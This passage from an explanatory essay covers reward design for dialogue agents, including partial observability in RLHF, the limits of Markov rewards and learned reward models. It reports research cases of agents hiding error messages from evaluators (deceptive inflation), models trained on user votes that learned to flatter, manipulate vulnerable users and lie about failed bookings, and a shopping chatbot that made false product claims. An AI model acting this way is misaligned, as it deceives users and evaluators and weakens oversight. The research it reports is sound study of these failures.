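Their main example is an agent that installs two pieces of graphics software and can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log contains nothing about the second piece, the evaluator assigns probability p to the installation having failed with a hidden error and 1 − p to the agent having skipped it. The values below are invented. A successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −7, and skipping the installation 0. Installation succeeds half the time.

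| What the agent does | True average | As judged, p = 0.1 | As judged, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |

A trusting evaluator (p = 0.1) trains the agent to hide errors, while a suspicious one (p = 0.9) trains it to use normal logging. With the numbers in this example, the behaviour switches at p = 0.71. Lang and colleagues trained agents in a small simulation of the example, and the switch occurred exactly where their theory predicted.

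In their other example, a suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. The normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds, but the agent can choose a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator assumes that no output means the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. A support agent would do much the same if it narrated every step to prove it was working.

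#### Why one of the two failures must occur

The theorem behind these examples assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. For each sequence of events, let the overestimate be the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't, and define the underestimate the other way round. Averaged over what an agent does, these are E⁺ and E⁻, so for any agent

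J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose that neither the truly best agent nor the one that looks best is best by the other measure. Switching from the first to the second raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side of the equation goes up. E⁺ must therefore have risen, E⁻ must have fallen, or both. If E⁺ and J_obs have both risen, the agent exhibits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If E⁻ and J have both fallen, it exhibits overjustification.

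The definitions are broad. Moving from support agent A to agent B raises E⁺ from 0.04 to 0.52, which is clearly deceptive inflation. It also lowers E⁻ from 0.04 to 0, because the judge no longer undervalues repairs whose owners left without saying anything. B also meets the definition of overjustification, although it does nothing to explain its work. The definition of deceptive inflation also doesn't require intent.

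Lang and colleagues note that J_obs equals J for an ideal evaluator who knows exactly which policy the agent follows. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without observing anything, by calculating the policy's expected return. They call this case unrealistic, but it explains why refitting the support judge on B's outcomes gave the right average for B.

The analysis leaves out agents that tell the evaluator what happened, such as an asset manager that falsely reports gains. Dialogue agents constantly report events to the evaluator, and their reports are often most of the evidence the evaluator has.

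#### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If the designer knew what evaluators believe after each observation, a learning method could account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that the method could still only narrow the true return function down to a set of functions that produce the same feedback. Two return functions produce the same feedback if their averages under the evaluator's beliefs differ by the same constant for every observation.

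For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, a value of 6 for both normal logging and hiding errors produces the same feedback as 2 for normal logging and 10 for hiding, because both pairs average 6. An agent trained on the second pair would hide errors, and more feedback of this kind would not correct it.

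In four small tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. The evaluators were simulated, and the method was given their exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return when there is no ambiguity.

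Real evaluators' beliefs are harder to determine. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences. An evaluator who had just read about unreliable chatbots could therefore give different feedback on the same conversation than one who had not.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach less demanding by no longer requiring evaluators to have a probability for every possible sequence of events. Instead, they judge a few features, such as whether the fault is fixed and whether the agent was kind, and their score is a weighted sum of the features they believe are present. Given those beliefs and the scores, a program can work out the weights.

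If evaluators always believe that a kind agent has also fixed the fault, and they give such conversations 10, the weights could be 9 for fixing and 1 for kindness, or the reverse. The scores are consistent with both. If the evaluators also see a curt agent that they believe fixed the fault, and give it 9, the weights must be 9 for fixing and 1 for kindness. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the believed features can reproduce every combination of features that really occurs.

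The method recovers what evaluators value even when they are wrong about what happened. But to score a new conversation, the program needs the conversation's true features, including whether the fault is fixed. Lang and Forré assume that the mapping from events to features is known. They later relax this assumption by suggesting that large AI models could supply suitable features. The paper is theoretical. The same-text argument would apply again to a model given only the transcript.

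### Better models and new observations

Some goals that seem to depend on the situation depend only on the transcript. A maths tutor's claim that 91 is prime is false in every possible case, so two identical transcripts can't differ in whether it is true. The first premise therefore fails, and the goal of stating only correct arithmetic passes the exact test on the transcript. Checking a long proof may be very hard, but the designer needs only a better model to do it. Whether advice contradicts something the user said earlier also depends only on the transcript.

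For the five goals in the first table, a better model can improve the average but can't decide between the paired cases.

| Goal | What a better model could use | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed | Reported symptoms and the usual success rate of each repair | A sensor reading or follow-up check |
| Claim true | General knowledge | Current data, if the fact changes |
| Advice understood | The user's questions and attempts to restate the advice | A new problem that the user solves unaided |
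| Consent freely given | Signs of pressure in the wording | Proof of identity and a private conversation |
| Relief that lasts | How similar users felt later | A message from the user the following week |

How often the designer needs the outside observation depends on what it is for. A designer comparing two agents may only need to check a random sample of conversations, and can use a model to estimate the results for the rest. But a bank needs the ledger entry for a customer's payment before it tells her that her money is safe.

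Consent is the hardest of the five to observe. No sensor can measure it, and asking the user again adds little if someone is pressuring them and can read the chat. A clinic can observe more by speaking to the patient alone, which also changes the situation. An agent that has only the chat window could be trained to recommend such a private conversation, and a program could check the transcript for that recommendation.

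## Goals about the whole conversation or about what could have happened

Suppose a delivery company lets its chat agent answer formally or informally, but doesn't want it to switch styles during a conversation. The transcript contains everything needed to check this. The goal can still be impossible to write as a reward function, because the agent maximises a sum of rewards for separate turns, and consistency depends on several turns together.

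### Three ways to define a task

The three kinds of task that Abel and colleagues define suit different instructions to the delivery agent.

- **A set of acceptable policies.** "Always be formal or always be informal." The reward function must give every acceptable policy the same expected return, and every other policy less.
- **An order on policies.** "Always being formal is best, always being informal is second best, and switching is worst."
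- **An order on trajectories.** "Solving the problem in four turns is better than solving it in eight, and either is better than not solving it." This ranks conversations, whichever policy produced them.

Some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction.

### Two questions and one style

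In the smallest dialogue version, a customer always asks when a parcel will arrive and then whether a neighbour can take it in. The agent can answer each question formally (F) or informally (I). The state records which question the customer has just asked, but not how the agent answered the first one.

Let r₁(F) be the reward for a formal first answer, r₂(I) the reward for an informal second answer, and so on. The two consistent policies, FF and II, must both beat the two inconsistent ones, FI and IF:

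1. FF beats FI: r₁(F) + γr₂(F) > r₁(F) + γr₂(I)
2. FF beats IF: r₁(F) + γr₂(F) > r₁(I) + γr₂(F)
3. II beats FI: r₁(I) + γr₂(I) > r₁(F) + γr₂(I)
4. II beats IF: r₁(I) + γr₂(I) > r₁(I) + γr₂(F)

Cancelling the common terms in the first inequality leaves γr₂(F) > γr₂(I), and doing the same in the fourth leaves γr₂(I) > γr₂(F). These contradict each other, so no choice of rewards and discount factor can satisfy all four inequalities. The second and third also contradict each other. The proof doesn't require FF and II to earn the same return, so it also applies to a company that prefers one consistent style to the other.

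Some goals can be written as reward functions only if acceptable policies may earn different returns. Suppose the agent must mention the delivery fee in at least one of its two answers. One point per mention, without discounting, gives a return of 2 for mentioning it twice, 1 for mentioning it once and 0 for never mentioning it, so every acceptable policy earns more than the unacceptable one. If all three acceptable policies had to earn the same return, a second mention could not change the return. A mention would then add nothing in either answer, and never mentioning the fee would earn the same return as the acceptable policies.

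A company that only wants a consistent agent at the end of training can reward formal answers. The best policy is then FF, which is consistent. But II earns less reward than FI or IF, so an agent that starts out informal earns more as soon as it begins to mix styles. If training stops early, the company may end up with an inconsistent agent.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists. It searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return, at least ε higher than the return of any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single choice. The algorithm maximizes ε, and a suitable reward exists if the maximum is above zero. In the two-question case, the returns of FF and II have the same sum as those of FI and IF, so ε can't exceed zero. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the problem, but a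 real dialogue has far too many possible histories to list.

When the researchers tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, Markov rewards nearly always failed to express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets aren't a good guide to what designers want, but the style goal resembles the sets that were harder to express, since its two acceptable policies differ in every answer.

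### Adding the history

The contradiction disappears if the second state includes one extra bit that records the style of the first answer. The reward function can then give 1 point if the second answer matches the first and 0 if it doesn't, so FF and II have a return of γ, and FI and IF have a return of 0. The first and fourth inequalities no longer conflict because they now concern rewards in different states.

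The contradiction comes back if the reward function's only input is the embedding of the agent's latest utterance, for the same reason that such a reward can't penalise repeated questions. Even if the agent can read the whole transcript, it earns no extra reward for matching its earlier style. A designer could instead compare the embeddings of successive utterances, or use an embedding of the conversation history that preserves style.

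With the full history as the state, a designer can express any ranking of a finite set of conversations. Each complete conversation h gets a value u(h), which the agent receives at the end (scaled up to cancel any discounting). A policy's expected return is then the average

J(π) = Σ P(h | π) u(h)

where P(h | π) is the probability that policy π produces conversation h. Some rankings of policies don't match any such average.

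For example, a shop may want its agent to treat customers equally. Two customers, Anna and Bilal, ask for the same refund in separate conversations. The shop accepts a refund for both or for neither, but not for just one. If each kind of customer accounts for half of all conversations, the four policies (refund both, neither, only Anna or only Bilal) produce the same contradiction as the two questions did. A complete transcript of Anna's conversation doesn't help, because it doesn't show what happened to Bilal. The shop could reward the correct decision, if it knows what that is, or compute rewards on pairs of conversations.

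### Never trading honesty for comfort

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine three kinds of goal that are difficult to express as a reward. One kind combines several objectives, as when a companion agent should be honest above all and comfort the user only as far as honesty allows. Suppose agent A never lies and scores 2 out of 10 for comfort, while agent B lies in one conversation in a thousand and scores 7. A single reward function could subtract a penalty w from the comfort score for each conversation that contains a lie. To rank A above B, 0.001w must exceed 5, so w must exceed 5,000. If B lied in one conversation in a million, w would have to exceed 5 million. Because policies can randomise, lies can be arbitrarily rare, so no finite penalty ranks every pair of agents correctly.

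Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward can express a combination of objectives, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … can. A single Markov reward therefore can't express strict priorities among objectives, except in degenerate cases such as when the objectives always agree. It usually also can't express the goal of maximizing an agent's worst score, or a rule that the agent must reach a minimum score on one objective before the others count.

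A large penalty for lying is often enough if the designer only needs the best policy. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, and the smallest non-zero difference in their rates of lying is one in a thousand. Any penalty above 10,000 then makes honesty outweigh comfort, because comfort can differ by at most 10 points. But penalties that large also magnify measurement errors. If a lie detector wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations, a penalty of 10,000 lowers their average score by 100 points, and the agent can gain much more by avoiding false alarms than by comforting anyone.

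The alternative is to keep the scores separate. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study rewards that are lists of numbers, compared in order of priority, with later numbers used only to break ties. In their simplest case, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. The first number then depends only on the probability of avoiding that outcome. If the outcome is "the agent lies", nothing after the first lie can matter, including further lies. Their general theory also allows a reward that penalises each lie separately.

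They say such priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon. A designer who would accept one white lie in a million conversations in return for much more comfort in all the others doesn't have this goal.

### Avoiding rare disasters

Skalse and Abate's paper also discusses goals about risk. If one wrong answer in a conversation is a nuisance but ten could ruin a user's finances, a designer might count the harm as the square of the number of errors.

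| Agent | Errors | Average errors | Average squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | One in every conversation | 1 | 1 |
| D | Ten in one conversation out of twenty, none in the others | 0.5 | 5 |

A reward of −1 per error gives D the higher return, but the designer prefers C. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories the same way, with γ at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. So no Markov reward can have the squared count as its return. Without discounting, a single error must lower the return by 1 wherever it occurs, so ten errors must lower it by 10, whereas the squared count would require 100.

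A reward that depends on history can penalize n errors by a total of n² points. The agent loses 1 point for the first error, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and 2n − 1 for the nth. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception for tree-shaped environments, where paths never rejoin, but give it little weight because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward wouldn't carry over to a different one. A dialogue whose state is the full history is tree-shaped. Neither objection applies here, since the rule needs only a running count of errors and works however users respond.

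A reward function can't express a limit on how often disasters happen, even if it takes the conversation's history into account. Suppose a bank allows at most one disaster per thousand conversations. A cautious agent causes none and scores 5 for usefulness, while a bold one causes two per thousand and scores 7. If these are the only two agents available, the best choice is to pick one at random with equal probability for each conversation, which scores 6 and just meets the limit. No reward function can rank this mixture above both agents, because its expected return is the average of theirs.

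### Leaving the user able to refuse

Skalse and Abate call a goal modal if it concerns what could happen as well as what does. "Leave the customer able to refuse" is an example. Suppose a furniture shop's agent writes "I've reserved the sofa for you", and the customer happily pays on delivery. A complete record of what happened would be the same whether or not she could have cancelled the reservation at any time, because she never tried to.

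They model such goals with a reward that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition function, which determines what can follow. They prove that an ordinary reward can rank policies in the same order in any one environment, but that no single ordinary reward can do so in every environment unless the goal didn't really depend on what was possible. The designer of the sofa agent could list the messages that commit a customer and penalise them, but the list for one shop would be wrong for the other.

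Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments the designer doesn't fully understand. For the furniture shop, the problem is less serious than they suggest. Cancellation terms are usually written down, and if the state includes a field for whether the customer can still cancel, one reward function works in both shops. It is harder to record whether a customer feels able to say no to a pushy agent.

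A reward function can score how an agent responds to a refusal only if customers sometimes refuse during training. If every simulated customer says yes, an agent that would accept a refusal and one that would ignore it have the same conversations and get the same rewards. The designer can fix this by adding simulated customers who refuse.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a learning method for modal goals but have not tested it. While learning its main task, the agent learns how well it could do a side task, such as returning to its starting point. The main reward shrinks towards zero when the side task becomes impossible. For the sofa agent, the customer would perform the side task, so the method would need a simulated customer who tries to back out at each point in the conversation.

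### What "almost no" means

Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards can express "almost no" tasks in any of these three classes. This conclusion covers all the ways of combining objectives or transforming returns, only a small minority of which are linear. Because it isn't based on the goals people actually have, it doesn't mean that reinforcement learning fails on almost every such task a designer might choose.

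Their standard for expressing a task is also strict, since the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly. If a designer only wants one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, a Markov reward can always do this by giving 0 for the actions the policy would choose and −1 for all others, but the designer must know the right behaviour in advance. A Markov reward also can't make a random policy the only optimal one, so it can't make opening with one of three jokes, each equally often, better than every other policy.

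Skalse and Abate chose the stricter standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason to care about the order of policies that training might produce, but a weaker reason to care about every pair, including pairs of terrible policies.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identify exactly when the reward hypothesis holds for a goal, meaning that maximising expected cumulative reward captures that goal. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, and they list five axioms that those preferences must satisfy. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

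| Axiom | What it requires | A conversational goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Being kind and being candid, if the designer can't say how they compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Using whichever agent most of three managers prefer, if the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
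| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Treating customers equally, or limiting the rate of disasters |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Never trading honesty for comfort |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same turn before two continuations multiplies the difference in their value by γ | Keeping to one style |

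The bank's limit on disasters makes its goal violate independence. The cautious agent is better than the bold one because the bold one exceeds the limit. But if each is mixed half and half with a third agent that causes no disasters and scores 4 for usefulness, both mixtures are within the limit. The one with the cautious agent scores 4.5 and the one with the bold agent scores 5.5, so the mixture with the bold agent is better.

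Continuity requires some mixture of a delightful honest agent and a liar to be exactly as good as a dull honest agent. Strict honesty violates this because any chance of a lie makes the mixture worse than the dull agent, while with no chance of a lie it is better.

The fifth axiom can be written as

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A means turn t followed by continuation A, and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. An earlier turn can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. The style goal requires a reversal, since a formal second answer is better after a formal first answer and worse after an informal one.

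Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if its value can be written as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), for some Markov reward r and discount function γ. The first four axioms are enough if the reward can depend on the history, because each turn's reward can then be the change in u that the turn causes. A history-dependent reward can therefore express a goal that violates only the fifth axiom, but not one that violates any of the others.

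They also discuss agents that lose reward for unpredictable returns. They trace the problem in their example to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state overcomes it. But a penalty on variance can also violate independence. If the penalty is three times the variance, an agent that always scores 1 ranks above one that always scores 0. Mixing each half and half with an agent that always scores 0 reverses the order, because the first mixture is worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 and the second is worth 0. A richer state may help the agent choose well, but it doesn't make the penalty an average over conversations.

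Modal goals conflict with an assumption made before the axioms, that two policies with the same distribution of histories are equally good. When no one refuses, an agent that would ignore a refusal can produce the same histories as one that would respect it.

#### Are the axioms reasonable?

A defender of reward can say that a designer whose preferences violate an axiom hasn't thought the goal through. This is plausible for transitivity, since a committee with circular preferences needs to settle them before it can choose an agent. It is less convincing for completeness, because a designer might reasonably doubt that kindness and candour can be measured on a common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that exclude such incomparable and incommensurable values.

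Equal treatment is a stronger counterexample because it is a sensible goal that violates independence. The best reply is to change what counts as a history. If one history contains all the shop's conversations in a day, it includes both Anna's and Bilal's refunds, and a reward at the end of the day can penalise unequal treatment. The bank could similarly penalise the actual number of disasters in a year, though this isn't quite the same as limiting the expected rate. The reward hypothesis still holds under this change, but an agent that receives one reward per year would have very little to learn from.

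### Alternatives to Markov rewards

Rewards based on the full history are flexible, but Abel and colleagues warn that the number of histories grows too quickly for learning. Twenty answers, each formal or informal, can follow over a million patterns, but the style goal depends only on whether the answers so far have been all formal, all informal, or mixed.

A reward machine keeps only this kind of summary. It is a small program that has a fixed set of internal states, updates its state after each turn, and determines the reward. The designer has to decide in advance what the states should record, and needs a reliable way to classify each reply as formal or informal.

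Linear temporal logic describes acceptable conversations with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A designer could write "always formal, or always informal", or "don't share medical details until the user consents". The agent earns 1 if the whole conversation satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is the probability that the conversation satisfies the formula. But a conversation that breaks the rule once scores the same as one that breaks it every turn. Skalse and Abate note that linear temporal logic can describe only what happens, whereas computation tree logic can also describe what is possible.

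In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying objectives. Reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other can't. The researchers argue that no option is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

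Goals such as the bank's limit on disasters need a formula that combines average scores over many conversations. Skalse and Abate suggest that if the formula is smooth, an agent could learn by following its gradient. Algorithms already exist for strict priorities and for constraints. But estimating the averages can take a lot of data. At a rate of one disaster per thousand conversations, 10,000 conversations would contain about ten disasters, give or take three.

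## Rewards learned from people and from model judges

Staff at a delivery company may agree on which of two apologies is better, even if the company can't define a good apology. Designers can use such judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts what people would prefer. The agent then learns to maximise the reward model's score, so nobody has to write the goal as a rule.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

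The usual procedure has four steps.

1. A language model writes two replies to the same message, or two whole conversations.
2. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, picks the better one.
3. The reward model gives the two options scores, R(A) and R(B), and uses the gap between them to predict the judge's choice.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the choices the judges actually made become more probable.

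The prediction in the third step comes from the logistic formula

P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose a customer's parcel is late. Reply A apologises and gives a new delivery date, while reply B only apologises. If R(A) = 1.5 and R(B) = 0.7, the gap is 0.8 and the formula gives A a probability of 0.69. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.37 if the judge picks A and 1.17 if the judge picks B, so the less probable choice changes the scores more. If 75% of judges pick A, the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

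*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reward network as a language model with one extra layer that turns the last token's hidden state into a number. The score is therefore a direction goal, w · v, like Llama Guard 2's harmfulness score. But training changes the hidden state v as well as the layer's weights w, so the network can learn new features that the judges' choices depend on.

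The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged, and comparisons between single replies can't determine where zero is. This doesn't matter if the agent only chooses between replies. But if the agent adds up scores over a conversation, a reward model with a typical score of +5 rewards long conversations and one with a typical score of −5 rewards short ones, although the judges expressed no opinion about length. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a version that adds up the rewards within each option before comparing them. If the options differ in length, a constant added to every reward no longer cancels, and the judges' choices can determine where zero is.

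A gap also reflects how consistently judges agree, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 99% of judges prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, a gap of 4.60, but only 75% prefer a reply with the correct refund deadline, a gap of 1.10, because some don't notice the error. If the scores add, the agent will choose a well-spelled reply with the wrong deadline over a correct one with a spelling mistake. The designer can prevent this by having informed judges compare those two replies directly.

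Reward models can also go wrong outside the range of their training data. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes hypothetical judges who like a few emojis, which leads to an agent that puts emojis in everything. She recommends keeping track of many reward functions that fit the data instead of settling on one. A reply with fifty emojis would then get an uncertain score instead of a high one. This doesn't help when the judges are consistently wrong.

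### What each judge sees

People can recognise tact, or an explanation pitched at the right level, even if they can't define it. When a goal passes the exact test, the designer still has to find the reward function, and comparisons offer a way to look for it.

Training a reward network on a judge's comparisons doesn't supply facts the judge lacked. If the judge reads only the transcript, the network can't distinguish a payment that was stopped from one that went through. A learned reward is therefore limited by what the judge sees and when the judge sees it.

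| Judge | What the judge sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | Two replies or two transcripts | After the reply or conversation |
| User who votes | The chat, plus the user's own circumstances and feelings | Usually right after a reply |
| Language model with a rubric | The transcript, a list of criteria and any facts the designer adds | After a turn or a conversation |
| Judge of simulated continuations | The chat so far and some ways it might continue | Before the real user replies |
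| Judge with hindsight | The chat and its outcome, real or simulated | After the user has acted |

Another difficulty, Van Roy points out, is that people may track different things than the agent does. An annotator might mark a reply down because the agent sounded impatient three turns earlier. A reward model that receives only the latest reply will treat that judgement as noise.

### User votes and the GPT-4o update

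Users know things that annotators don't, such as whether the boiler is warm. But they usually can't see what an agent does outside the chat. Dragan imagines asking an agent to book a table at a full restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with hers, and she gives it a thumbs up because she has a reservation.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update added user votes to the model's training rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

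The new reward signal came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI combines several signals in training, and it believes its changes together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in weights can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on votes, and a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If votes have 30% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 35%, the flattering reply wins by 7.05 to 6.95.

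OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The trial with users measured votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It therefore relied on much the same judges as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please those judges would also do well in the trial.

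The episode is good evidence that sycophancy can get past a developer's checks, but weaker evidence that votes caused it. The same update changed the use of memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the votes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later regret advice, though a user who never discovers a mistake may stay satisfied.

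### Manipulation learned from simulated votes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model learns from votes alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and about 128,000 opening situations. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. They labelled the best-rated conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated as thumbs down, trained the model on those labels, and repeated the process with the new model. Their training method can learn from individually labelled conversations instead of pairs.

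| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, and enjoys it if they do | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

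The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In another therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved well with almost everyone else.

A policy can choose a different reply in each state, so an agent can exploit one kind of user without losing reward from the others, provided the text shows which kind it is talking to. Making vulnerable users rarer gives the agent fewer examples to learn from, but it doesn't change which replies earn the most reward from them. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on average.

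Targeted harm is also easy to miss. If the model behaves harmfully in 90% of conversations with the vulnerable 2% of users, 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, and a random sample of 50 would include none of them 40% of the time. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change in their models.

They tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting, even when such examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model replaced its lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to discourage users from travelling.

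The researchers got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad advice. They also call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments show that models can learn to find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but they don't measure how often real people give it. The conversations were also only one or two turns long. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm.

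Williams and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence from real people. That support now looks weaker. In the study's programming half, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from human judgements. A later critique on the ICLR conference's blog, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, questions the experimental set-up and reports a failed replication in the only setting it tested.

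### Tests on newer models

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts from a factual source, such as a product description. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each read two competing messages and chose one. The models then learned to write messages like the majority's choice. In the version shown below, they also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

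A separate model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with their sources to look for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
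| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of flagged messages rose in five of these six cases and fell in the other. Some of the changes are tiny. On the sales task, with one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen would go from about 9 misleading pitches to 13. Its increase on social media is much larger and harder to dismiss. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods.

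The simulated buyers saw only the pitches, with no product description to check them against. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, real people chose the trained Llama model's version 56.2% of the time. This shows that persuasion learned from simulated buyers can work on people, but not that those people ended up with the wrong product.

More recent work measures effects on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, describes experiments in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. They don't test the effect of training a model on votes, but a developer could use the same measures before and after such training.

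### Waiting for the outcome

Users would give more accurate feedback if they voted after seeing how the advice had worked. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with simulated shoppers. Each shopper chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper has to ask about them.

The researchers defined the shopper's true utility as follows.

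- Buying nothing is worth 0.
- Buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1.
- Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If a shopper needs an 8K television and the suitable ones cost £500 and £800, buying the dearer one is worth 500/800 = 0.625.

In ordinary training, a language model playing the shopper rated the service as soon as the chat ended. The chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose steadily, while true utility fell until it was negative. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A shopper who believed this would be satisfied when rating the chat, and would discover the error only after the television arrived.

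With hindsight feedback, the shopper first makes a decision, and a language model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The judge rates the service after seeing the outcome. The chatbot trained on these ratings told the shopper that none of the televisions was 8K, and satisfaction and true utility rose together. Liang and colleagues also report higher utility and satisfaction in an online study with people.

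The method removes an incentive for the chatbot to lie. With immediate feedback, the chatbot can get a better rating by raising the shopper's expectations with false claims. With hindsight, the rating depends on a simulated outcome, and the simulator doesn't receive the chatbot's claims. The simulator may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by what it says to the shopper.

A rating given in hindsight can still leave out a loss. A shopper who buys a working 8K television for £800 may never learn about the one for £500, and the rating won't reflect that loss unless someone tells them. The researchers therefore tested both limited and complete information about outcomes, and even limited information gave much better results than immediate feedback.

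The simulator's task was also easier than it would be in many real conversations, because the researchers had written a table of every product's features. A company has no such table showing whether a particular customer's boiler works, so it has to wait for the real outcome to judge the repair.

### Rubrics scored by a language model

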